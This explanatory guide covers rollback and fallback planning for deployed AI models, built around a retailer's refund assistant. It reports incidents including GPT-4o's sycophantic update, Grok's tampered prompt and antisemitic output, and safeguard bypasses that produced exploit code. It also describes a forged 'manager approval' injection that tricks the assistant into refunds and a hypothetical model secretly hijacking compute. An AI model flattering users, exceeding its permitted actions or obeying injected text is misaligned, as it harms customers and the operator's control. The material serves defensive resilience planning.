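# Rollback and fallback planning for deployed AI models

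## What do rollback and fallback mean for an AI model?

Rollback and fallback are two ways to keep an AI service running after a model has gone wrong. A rollback returns the service to an earlier version of its model or configuration. A fallback is another model, ordinary software or a person that serves users when the intended model cannot or should not. Software companies have long used both when a new release crashed. AI models are harder to handle because a model can give harmful answers without any technical fault, and because its behaviour depends on more than the model itself. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model flatter users. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a US government order, and the general public had no access to Fable 5 for almost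 three weeks (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Suppose a retailer's website has an assistant that answers questions about deliveries and pays out small refunds. The retailer sends each customer's message to an AI company, which runs the model on its own servers (a hosted model) and returns an answer. The AI company is the developer, which trains and supplies the model, and the retailer is the deployer, which uses it in a product. Then the assistant starts granting refunds that the retailer's policy forbids. The retailer has four broad responses, which differ in what the customer still receives.

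| Response | What the retailer does | What the customer still receives |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Goes back to last month's model version or settings | The same assistant, behaving (with luck) as it did last month |
| Fallback | Hands the work to another model, a menu of fixed options or a human agent | Help from a different source, perhaps slower or narrower |
| Restriction | Keeps the model but removes a function, or limits who may use it and how much | The assistant without refunds, or with a cap on messages |
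| Shutdown | Switches the model off and puts nothing in its place | A notice that the service is unavailable |

One incident can involve several of these at once. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This was a shutdown for a business whose product relied on Fable 5 alone, but a business that could switch to an older Claude model had a fallback. Since Fable 5 returned, restriction and fallback can both apply to a single message. When a classifier (a smaller automated system that checks requests or answers and can block them) stops a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

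A plan can also list a fallback that the company couldn't actually use. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a proposal for bringing AI into firms' continuity planning, argues that a fallback without resources behind it does not count as a control. Companies routinely name human staff as their backup, but this works only if they employ enough people who can still do the job without the AI and who practise doing it. For example, a retailer that closed its call centre when it introduced an AI assistant has no human fallback, even if its plan lists one.

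### The parts of a deployed service

People speak of "the model" as though it were one object. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model more carefully, as a system that takes in text, puts it through a hidden procedure and returns text. The procedure may include processing before and after the language model, more than one language model, and other components. For the retailer's assistant the parts are roughly these:

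- the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which sit on the developer's servers;
- the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives ahead of every conversation;
- the classifiers;
- the tools, meaning the connections through which the model looks up an order or pays a refund;
- stored conversation data, including anything the assistant keeps about a customer between visits;
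- the settings and serving software, which determine how long the model reasons, which server handles a request and how the system picks each next word.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how much the parts around the weights matter. Anthropic built both on the same underlying model, but released one to the public with strong safeguards and the other with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

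An operator can restore one part of the system and still not get the old behaviour. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for six weeks that it had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that the weights had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the trouble to three other changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, which it reversed on April 7. A change on March 26 introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for an hour, and engineers fixed it on April 10. On April 16 the company added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers, and it removed the line on April 20. So a user on April 8 had the old reasoning default back but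 might still have been affected by the bug. Switching from Opus 4.7 to the older Opus 4.6 would not have avoided the effect of the length cap either, since one of Anthropic's tests showed a 3% drop for both models.

A recent change can also worsen or expose an older fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure bugs in August and September 2025. One bug, starting on August 5, sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. On August 29 a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made this much worse, and at the peak 16% of requests were misrouted. Undoing that change would presumably have only reduced the problem to its earlier size; engineers had to correct the routing itself. A different bug surfaced when engineers rewrote some code and removed an old workaround that they believed was no longer necessary. The workaround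 had been masking a deeper fault in the software that picks each next word. A rollback did help in this case, but the company had to roll back each model separately, Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and Opus 3 on September 12.

Stored data and outside actions are harder still to reverse. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what a full recovery may have to restore: the earlier configuration, the versions of tools and interfaces, the routing, and the steps for moving stored data between formats. If the faulty version wrote to the system's long-term memory, the operator may also need a saved copy of that memory. If it wrote to outside systems, the operator needs transactions that cancel the earlier ones, and some effects can't be cancelled this way. The retailer can restore last month's assistant in minutes, but that doesn't recover the refunds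 it has already paid. The restored assistant may also read a saved conversation in which the faulty version promised a customer money.

There is a little experimental evidence on how often returning to the previous version works. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to embodied agents, which are AI systems that act through a body such as a robot's. After each upgrade, it disturbed the agents with noisy sensors, delayed movements, unfamiliar conditions or all of these together. Rollback succeeded in 79.6% of attempts, give or take 6.2 percentage points. Unsafe behaviour stayed low afterwards, but task success only partly recovered. The success rate for rollback shouldn't be assumed to apply to a chat assistant. The partial recovery is not very surprising, because restoring old software doesn't fix a noisy sensor. A deployer would have a similar problem if its customers or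 data had changed, since rollback wouldn't reverse those changes.

### Safety triggers and security triggers

The cause of a rollback determines what the operator has to restore. A safety-triggered rollback is a response to harm, or the threat of harm, from the model's own behaviour or capability. A security-triggered rollback is a response to someone gaining unauthorised access to, altering or stealing a model, its data or its systems. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) draws a similar distinction based on intent, in which safety concerns unintended harm and security concerns deliberate attack.

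In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The bot stopped replying for a time, and xAI removed the faulty code, Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. This was a safety trigger, because the company's own update made the bot behave badly. The suspension of Fable 5 is another example, though it concerned the model's capability more than its behaviour. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had used prompts to bypass the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic disputes that this was dangerous, saying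 weaker models could do the same.

The clearest security case involves Drift, an AI chatbot much like the retailer's assistant, which Salesloft makes and many businesses put on their websites. Krebs on Security (2025) described how, in August 2025, hackers used stolen access tokens, the digital keys that let one program into another, to copy large amounts of data from the Salesforce customer databases connected to Drift. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. The companies involved cancelled the tokens and disconnected the product, according to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*. Restoring an earlier version of the chatbot's model would not have helped, because the stolen tokens would still have worked. If someone instead slipped corrupted examples into the data from which the retailer's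 model learns, returning to weights from before the intrusion would fix the model, provided that the developer could date the intrusion.

Some events are both security and safety failures. On May 14, 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular answer on a political topic, according to the xAI statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For some hours the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. The altered prompt was the security failure, and the answers were the safety failure. xAI reversed the change, which dealt with the answers but would not have stopped the same person from making the same edit again. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that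 xAI also admitted the change had got around its code review and promised further checks on its employees.

Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards, are hard to classify as either safety or security matters. Lin and colleagues would count an attacker's jailbreak as a security matter because the attacker means harm. Under the definition of a security trigger given above, it is a safety matter because the attacker has altered and stolen nothing. The second classification seems more useful for planning a rollback, since there are no keys to cancel or intruder to remove, and the repair lies in the model or its classifiers. An operator who treats every incident as a break-in will miss such cases. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes more broadly in *AI incident response plans* that plans inherited from cybersecurity leave out inaccurate or biased output. It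 advises companies to bring in temporary alternatives while they contain the damage.

### The 2023 "Deployment Corrections" framework

An early and fairly complete statement of all this came from a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, started from the premise that testing before release will not find every serious danger. Some dangers show up only in the open world, and users keep finding ways to make a released model more capable, for instance by giving it tools. Developers therefore need ways to pull back a model that is already in use. The framework sorts these into five kinds:

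- *User-based restrictions*: block particular people or groups, or keep access open only to an approved list.
- *Access frequency limits*: cap the number of prompts, outputs, users or applications.
- *Capability or feature restrictions*: filter the output, shorten the text that the model can take in at once, limit how far it can act alone, or stop customers from training it further.
- *Use case restrictions*: forbid high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing.
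- *Shutdown*: take the model off the market, cut the power to the machines that run it, destroy it, or bar its return until independent reviewers approve.

The list covers only what a developer takes away, so it leaves out rollback and fallback, which replace what was removed. The authors do not assume that an older version will be safe. Their entry on market removal allows a developer to pull previous versions too when it is unclear whether going back would solve the problem. In one hypothetical case, a model secretly hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power, and the company refuses to bring back any earlier models until it has found out whether they could do the same.

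The work falls into four stages adapted from cybersecurity practice. In *preparation*, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds that will trigger a correction, and writes a response plan that specifies who may make decisions. In *monitoring and analysis*, the developer watches the model in use and separates real incidents from false alarms. In *execution*, the developer alerts the authorities, judges the severity, applies the correction, and moves customers to their fallbacks. In *recovery and follow-up*, the developer repairs the model, tests it before returning it to service, notifies and compensates customers, and reviews the causes.

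The most practical advice for deployers is to plan fallbacks before an incident. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and their downstream users to agree on fallbacks in advance, especially where an interruption could hurt someone, and to require them in their contracts. The options include continued access for an approved list of customers, a previous model, software without AI, and human operators. In one of their examples, someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen, so safety-critical customers keep their access and everyone else is moved to the previous generation. The retailer would be moved too, so it should check beforehand whether its assistant works on the older model. It might not, because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, a model with a smaller limit on text will fail on any prompt above that limit. They add that in some settings, such as the decision to launch a nuclear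 weapon, limiting the AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

This is a proposal rather than a test of practice. Its three worked cases are fictional, and the real shutdowns it cites are of little help because Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone depended on them. Some of the proposed tools have since become ordinary products. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for vendors with documented procedures for slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a model version with notice and closing the whole platform, and found four that partly offer this. The documentation doesn't show whether the procedures work under pressure.

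### Publicly released weights

The framework excludes models whose weights anyone can download, because its authors consider the restrictions largely unenforceable there. Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can change or withhold the answer. An open-weight model comes with the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads), a description of the architecture and working code. Anyone who has these can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't control its answers.

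The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the release of weights as irreversible. The developer cannot roll back every copy. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and companies that have built on the flawed version inherit its flaws. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that the developer also cannot see who is running the model. Watermarks in the output, or fingerprints that link a modified copy to its source, may help to trace a model, but they are harder to maintain in open-weight models, and tracing a copy does not stop people from using it. Theft has much the same effect as release, since a developer would probably have no control over stolen copies either.

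The limit affects the developer's ability to recall a model, but a deployer can still roll back its service. If the retailer ran its assistant on downloaded weights, it could return to an older copy, and no developer or export order could switch that copy off remotely. Nobody could oblige the retailer to install a safety fix either. O'Brien and colleagues see cloud computing companies as a partial remedy. Most large deployments run in these companies' data centres, and the companies could identify a harmful deployment and shut it down even when the model is open. They could not shut down a copy running on somebody's own hardware.

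## How is a replacement model chosen and documented before an incident?

A replacement target is the specific version or system that an operator names in advance as what will take over. The usual choice is the previous version, which has a real advantage: the operator has already run it with customers. But it earned that record with an older prompt and older tools, and against people who knew fewer ways to trick it. Before the retailer names any target for its customer-service assistant, it should check five things:

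1. The target does not share the fault that the retailer suspects in the current model.
2. The retailer has evaluated it recently, on the tasks it would take over.
3. Its known weaknesses are acceptable for those tasks.
4. It meets the same data and legal terms as the current model.
5. Its developer will not retire it soon.

### How the previous version can fail

Successive versions usually have a lot in common. The developer may have trained both on much of the same data, and the deployer probably runs both behind the same prompt, tools and classifiers. Changing the model won't fix a fault in one of these shared parts, such as the length cap in Claude Code that affected both Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The retailer can't fully settle this test in advance because it doesn't know which fault will occur. It can write down what each target shares with the current model, and name a second target that shares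 less.

The evaluation is often out of date because prompts and models change together. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, treats a prompt as a specification of behaviour that another model may interpret differently. It adds that one customer query can pass through several model calls, such as those that check safety, work out what the customer wants and write the answer, and that each needs checking again when the model changes. Tursio, the company behind *Prompt Migration* (2025), took a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model version the first time, and expects later migrations to take a couple of weeks now that it has a procedure.

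Restoring the old prompt with the old model doesn't fully solve this, because last spring's prompt may state last spring's refund policy. The retailer needs a prompt that suits the older model and contains today's policy, and it has to test the two together. The date of the test also matters. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual trial, Claude Sonnet 4 produced a database function that passed every test, and the next day the function failed a check for safe encoding. The likely cause was an unannounced change in the serving infrastructure. This is a single observation, but it is a reason to distrust a six-month-old test result, even for a model that has supposedly stayed the same.

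A rollback can also reopen a weakness that a later update fixed. Suppose customers discovered over the summer that the assistant would pay a refund if their message included a line pretending to come from the store manager. In September the developer released an update that ignores such lines. If the retailer rolls back in December, the trick works again, and some customers will remember it. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss this because the old version still answers honest messages correctly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes the same effect when one classifier replaces another. The new classifier can still label a normal input correctly but lose the old one's resistance to a manipulated copy of that input.

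*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of tests that includes every important failure seen so far. The operator runs it whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change. The retailer should run the same tests on its replacement targets. One failed test need not rule out a target, since the retailer could use the old version with refunds switched off.

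Data and legal terms are easy to overlook when the replacement is an older version of the same model. The older version may be available only on another cloud platform, in another country or under a different contract. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns that Amazon's and Google's platforms set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so a version retired on one platform may still be available on another. If a retailer switches platforms to keep using that version, a different company will handle its customers' messages. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires an operator to explain to users where and how it uses and stores data, and the retailer's explanation could become wrong as soon as it switches.

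*AI Assurance* puts a model's retirement at 12 to 18 months after general release, which fits several recent cases. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, exactly a year after the date in the model's name. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, after sixteen months. Some models last longer. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, will remain available to developers until January 2027. Still, the previous version will usually be retired before the current one, so a rollback target that passed every test in the spring may no longer be available by winter.

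### The negative flip rate

The second and third tests need a measure of how much would change for customers, and accuracy alone is a poor one. Two models can each get nine answers in ten right and fail on entirely different questions. A negative flip is a case that the current model gets right and its replacement gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give a simple example from an upgrade: the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor Qwen 3 named the howler monkey. For a rollback target, the rate is:

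*negative flip rate = cases the current model gets right and the target gets wrong ÷ all test cases*

Suppose the retailer has 200 saved customer messages with agreed correct answers. The current model handles 180 of them correctly. The retailer tests two possible replacements, the previous version of the same model and a model from another developer, and each handles 176 correctly.

| Result on the 200 messages | Previous version | Other developer's model |
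|---|---|---|
| Both the current model and the target right | 170 | 160 |
| Current right, target wrong (negative flips) | 10 | 20 |
| Current wrong, target right | 6 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 14 | 4 |
| Target's accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| Negative flip rate | 5% | 10% |

The retailer's two candidate replacements are equally accurate. The previous version would get 10 messages wrong that the current model answers correctly, and the other model would get 20 wrong. But the previous version also fails on 14 of the 20 messages that the current model gets wrong, while the other model fails on only 4 of them. If the incident involves one of those 14, switching to the previous version would not help. There is good reason to name both a similar model and a different one as replacements, because the similar model disrupts fewer correct answers and the different model is more likely to avoid the fault.

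The rate counts every flip equally, so somebody has to read the flipped cases. Ten slightly clumsy delivery estimates matter less than one $500 refund to the wrong person. A test of this size can also miss rare failures. If a target makes no wrong refunds in 200 refund requests, its true error rate could still be about 1.5% (a common rule of thumb divides three by the number of cases). At a thousand refund requests a day, that would be 15 wrong refunds daily.

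Published rates don't all use the same denominator. Sheng and Lu divide by the number of cases that the model being replaced got right, so the retailer's 5% would become 5.6% (10 out of 180). The record should therefore give the counts as well as the percentage.

### From image classifiers to language models

The measure comes from research on upgrading image classifiers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon, 2020) considers a user whose improved photo software starts to mislabel old pictures that it used to label correctly. The paper compares two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting point. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If gains and losses were equal, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images without changing overall accuracy.

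One remedy is to train the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images that the old one got right. In one experiment, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the output of many networks cut the negative flip rate further, to 1.70%, but required 187 million parameters, compared with 12 million for a single network.

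*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) applied the idea to language tasks and added a second measure, the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips. In the retailer's example, this is 10 of 24 errors for the previous version and 20 of 24 for the other model. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that simply retraining a model on more data produced many negative flips, and *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addressed those that appear when an image classifier gains new categories. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), some of this research caps the flip rate at a chosen value during training. A deployer can't retrain a hosted model, but it can set a similar cap and reject any target with a flip rate above,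 say, 8%.

All this work concerns upgrades from an old model to a new one, whereas a rollback goes the other way. The number of flips in a rollback, minus the number in the upgrade, equals the number of correct answers the upgrade gained. In the retailer's table, going back to the previous version breaks 10 answers and the upgrade broke 6. The difference of 4 matches the upgrade's gain from 176 correct answers to 180. So if a developer reduces flips in its upgrades without changing accuracy, later rollbacks will break fewer answers too.

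Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured the effects of both upgrading a model and returning to the older version. They had successive versions of several models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, using the same prompts. Upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of the grades from right to wrong, and going back did the same to 21.8%. Yu and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the grades that the replaced model had got right, but the gap between them matches the difference in accuracy only if they are shares of all grades. If so, going back lost more than half of the grades that Llama 3.1 had got right. These models are small and did badly at the task, so the size of the loss may be different for a large commercial model.

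An older version can also perform better. With a simple prompt, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini broke 28.0% of the grades, and accuracy on one test set fell from 55.8% to 35.6%. Going back would have repaired far more grades than it broke. With a prompt that made the models work through a list of questions, the same upgrade raised accuracy on that test set from 39.0% to 45.1%. The retailer therefore can't tell from version numbers or somebody else's results whether changing versions will make its own assistant better or worse. Small version changes do seem safer. With the simple prompt, only 2.3% of the grades broke between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

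In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran a more careful experiment on models that a business might use. They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. Xu and Wu report the effects of upgrades, but reversing the comparison gives the effect of a rollback from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.5.

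| Type of question | Change in average score on going back | Questions reliably lost | Questions reliably regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | −1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Olympiad mathematics | +4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| Following instructions | +3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Even in mathematics, where the older model was better on average, a rollback would have lost correct answers on 9% of the questions. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still had room to improve, so an easier workload would probably show less change. Their advice to look beyond the average still seems right.

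Xu and Wu's instruction-following results also affect how the retailer should test. Nearly all of the older model's advantage came from following the exact format. When Xu and Wu ignored small formatting differences, the gap shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04. A customer reading a reply wouldn't care about these differences, but software that reads a refund instruction might reject the instruction because of them. *Test Before You Deploy* found similar breakages between Claude versions. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4 wrote one task in the wrong programming language.

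Running each test once is also not enough, because a model can give different answers to the same question. With one answer per question, Xu and Wu saw 175 apparent losses across all their comparisons. Only 87 of these were reliable, and another 115 reliable losses did not show up.

Predicting which answers will break would take less work than testing them all. Sheng and Lu tried this on small open-weight models and found no signal that worked in every case. The model's own confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often on hard mathematics and code. They also made a first attempt at sending only the risky cases back to the old model. These methods need access to a model's internal numbers, which hosted models don't expose, so for now the retailer has to test.

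### What official guidance asks operators to write down

Official guidance covers how to roll back better than it covers which version to roll back to. The Australian government advises its agencies to define a full rollout and rollback strategy that protects data from corruption. It also advises them to check that a new deployment is healthy before sending it traffic, and to return automatically to the last stable version after a predefined critical failure. For any other failure, a person should analyse the problem and decide. This advice is sensible, but "last stable version" is a weaker condition than the five tests, because a version can run for months without crashing and still pay refunds on forged approvals.

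The US guidance says more about what to keep on file. NIST's *Manage* belongs to the playbook that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes with its AI Risk Management Framework. Its item 2.4 concerns how to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. NIST suggests that organisations:

- regularly review their plans for backup systems and the thresholds that would trigger a switch;
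- work out what the switch would do to connected systems;
- preserve material for forensic, regulatory and legal review;
- set criteria for bringing a corrected component back.

Item 2.1 adds that organisations should consider workable alternatives without AI. NIST calls the playbook voluntary and is revising the framework behind it.

The ETSI standard is firmer on some points. Developers and operators "shall" create, test and maintain a recovery plan, and "shall" re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, which would include a replacement. The standard also recommends that developers log every change to system prompts and configuration, and offer versioned interfaces so that operators can respond to model changes. Operators only "should" make sure they can restore a known good state, which the standard doesn't define. Because the standard mainly addresses attacks, this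 is presumably a state from before an intruder altered anything. After a safety failure, the operator instead needs to know whether the earlier state behaved well. NIST is still developing more detailed US controls, now named *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

Equinor's *Model rollback*, an unfinished page of the Norwegian energy company's own instructions, is more concrete about the technical part of the record. It tells staff to tag each model they train with the exact version of the code behind it, including the software environment and parameter settings. The retailer doesn't train its model, but it can store the prompt, tool permissions and settings in the same way.

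Restoring old settings can break a rollback. In the version of its programming interface dated October 21, 2026, Anthropic removed temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choice is, and two related settings. Requests that still contain them return an error. A retailer that restored last spring's settings exactly could get error messages instead of answers, so the record should also give the interface version.

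### Providers' recommended replacements

The large providers publish a recommended replacement for each model they retire, which seems to give customers a ready-made choice. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, and it may shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Both tell customers to test before they switch. OpenAI advises running representative requests on the old and new models and comparing the output, speed and cost.

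These recommendations are meant to help customers leave an old model, so they point to newer ones, and neither company lists a replacement for a model it still fully supports. A retailer that has an incident with its current model will therefore probably find no replacement listed. If one is listed, the provider has not tested it on the retailer's prompt, refund tool or past failures. The results for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini show how badly a switch within one product line can go for a particular task.

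Providers also change which replacements they recommend. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the image model gpt-image-1.5 on December 1, and in August OpenAI's *Deprecations* still recommended gpt-image-2 as the replacement. On November 10, OpenAI announced that it would retire gpt-image-2 on February 10, 2027. A customer who waited until December 1 to switch to gpt-image-2 would have had ten weeks before needing to switch again. Anthropic also updates the recommendations in its old notices. Its entry for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it retired in February 2026, now recommends Sonnet 5.5, a model that apparently came out seven months after that retirement.

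Model names can also be ambiguous. In *Clarification needed*, a June 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the plain name gpt-5-mini would keep working after OpenAI shut down the dated version, and which model it would reach. Both names are on OpenAI's November retirement list. A rollback record should therefore specify a snapshot (a dated version of a model that does not change after release) wherever the provider offers one. The provider's recommended replacement is a good first candidate for testing, and the retailer can record it as a target once it passes.

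### A rollback record for the retailer's assistant

The record below continues the invented example. The first target is the previous version, which is still vulnerable to forged manager approvals, so the retailer would run it with refunds switched off. The second target comes from another developer and would change more answers, but the retailer could still use it if a problem affected all of the first developer's models. The retailer counts a message as handled correctly only if the model gets it right in at least nine of ten runs.

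| | Current model | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Developer A, September 14, 2026 | Developer A, March 2, 2026 | Developer B, July 20, 2026 |
| Main test, December 1, 2026 (200 messages) | 180 right | 176 right; 10 negative flips (5%); 14 shared errors | 176 right; 20 negative flips (10%); 4 shared errors |
| Past failures, December 1, 2026 (12 cases) | 12 passed | 11 passed; pays refunds on forged manager approvals | 12 passed |
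| Format of tool instructions | All readable | All readable | 3 unreadable on December 1; all readable on December 3 after a prompt change |
| Do not use if | n/a | Developer A has an outage, a break-in or an order to suspend its models; or the fault is among the 14 shared errors | Developer B has an outage or a break-in; or the fault is among the 4 shared errors |
| Prompt | No. 31 | No. 24, with the refund policy of November 1 | No. B-6, with the refund policy of November 1 |
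| Tools | Order lookup; refunds up to $50 | Order lookup; refunds off | Order lookup; refunds up to $20 |
| Other settings | Medium reasoning; interface version of October 2026 | Medium reasoning; interface version of October 2026 | Developer B's defaults on December 3 |
| Data and legal terms | Main contract | Main contract; same country | Separate contract, signed October 5; same country; privacy notice names Developer B |
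| Reserved capacity | Full peak load | Full peak load | 40% of peak load; other customers go to staff |
| Earliest retirement | September 14, 2027 | March 2, 2027 | July 20, 2027 |

The remaining entries apply to both targets:

- **Expiry:** March 1, 2027, the day before Developer A could retire the first target. The record lapses sooner if anyone changes the current model, a prompt or a tool.
- **Owner:** the head of customer-service systems, who repeats the tests and signs the next record. The engineer on call may switch to either target without asking.
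- **If neither target is usable:** the order-status page, which uses no AI, and the staff queue. This applies when the fault lies in the order database or the refund tool, since every model would inherit it.
- **Notices:** notification list no. 4 in the incident folder, with a printed copy at the service desk.

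## What does it take to restore an earlier version?

Going back to an earlier version can take a few minutes or most of a day, depending mainly on whether that version is already running somewhere. A careful restoration has seven steps:

1. Stop the rollout, so that no more customers reach the faulty version.
2. Preserve evidence by copying the faulty version's prompt, settings and logs before anyone overwrites them.
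3. Apply a quick mitigation, such as switching refunds off.
4. Load the old version onto enough servers to carry the traffic.
5. Move traffic to it in stages.
6. Check how it behaves, using the saved tests and a sample of live conversations.
7. Confirm that no traffic still reaches the faulty version.

The order can change. If the retailer's assistant is paying wrong refunds every minute, someone should switch refunds off first and copy the logs immediately afterwards.

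According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that the model's behaviour was wrong, too late to halt the rollout. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Engineers need good evidence because they can struggle to reproduce a fault even while it is still happening. During the infrastructure bugs of 2025, privacy rules limited when Anthropic's engineers could read users' conversations, especially those that users had not reported. During the Claude Code problems of 2026, two unrelated experiments made one of the bugs hard for Anthropic to reproduce. The retailer's log should record which model version, prompt and experiment were used for each answer. The retailer should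 also decide in advance who may read customers' conversations during an incident.

Operators can easily declare a restoration finished too early. When Anthropic was sending some requests to the wrong servers in 2025, its routing was "sticky", so a user who had reached a wrong server once would probably reach it again. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, nearly twice the peak share of requests that were misrouted. The company released a fix on September 4, but it didn't reach all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's until September 16, and it took longer to reach Amazon's. The retailer should count requests by model version on every route into its assistant, including the phone app and any scheduled jobs, until the faulty version's count stays at zero.

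### Why gradual release makes reversal cheaper

In a gradual release, a small share of traffic goes to the new version while the old one serves everyone else. Engineers call the part of the new system that takes this share a canary. AWS's *Use canary traffic shifting* describes this process in SageMaker, Amazon's cloud service for running models. SageMaker starts a second set of servers with the new version and sends them, for example, 25% of requests. Automatic alarms then monitor for problems for a set period. If an alarm goes off, all traffic returns to the old servers, which are still running. Otherwise, the remaining traffic moves to the new servers, the alarms monitor for another period, and SageMaker then shuts down the old servers.

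Until that shutdown, a reversal takes little work because nobody has to load anything, and if the alarm comes early, few customers have encountered the fault. The drawback is having to run two sets of servers for a while. Amazon's sample settings keep the old servers for only ten minutes after the final monitoring period. That would be far too short for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI needed about two days after the full release to recognise.

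The alarms also have to measure the failures that matter. GitLab, which makes a platform for writing and releasing software, runs some of its services on an internal system called Runway. Its most cautious setting, according to GitLab's *Deployment Strategies*, moves a new version region by region through 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of traffic. Runway rolls back automatically if the new version's rate of server errors stays 50% too high for five minutes. But a model that pays an incorrect refund causes no server error. Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 refund requests a day and sends 5% of them to a new version that wrongly pays one in a hundred. The new version would handle 50 requests a day and make a wrong payment about once every two days, so the canary would have to run for weeks to show a pattern.

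Even a long trial can mislead. OpenAI had tried the GPT-4o update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for any change that might make the model less capable, along with broader tests.

### How spare capacity sets the recovery time

Consider an operator that runs a model on its own servers and has to replace a faulty version at the busiest time of day. All of these figures are assumptions:

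- Customers send 120 requests per second.
- One server handles 4 requests per second, so the service needs 30 servers.
- Loading the old version onto a server takes 10 minutes.
- The operator has spare machines and can load 5 of them at once.
- The faulty version keeps answering whatever the old version can't yet take.

*loading time = (servers needed − servers held ready) ÷ 5 × 10 minutes*

| Servers held ready with the old version | Time until the old version carries everything | Requests the faulty version answers meanwhile |
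|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 minutes | 252,000 |
| 10 | 40 minutes | 120,000 |
| 20 | 20 minutes | 36,000 |
| 30 | Only the time to redirect traffic | Almost none |

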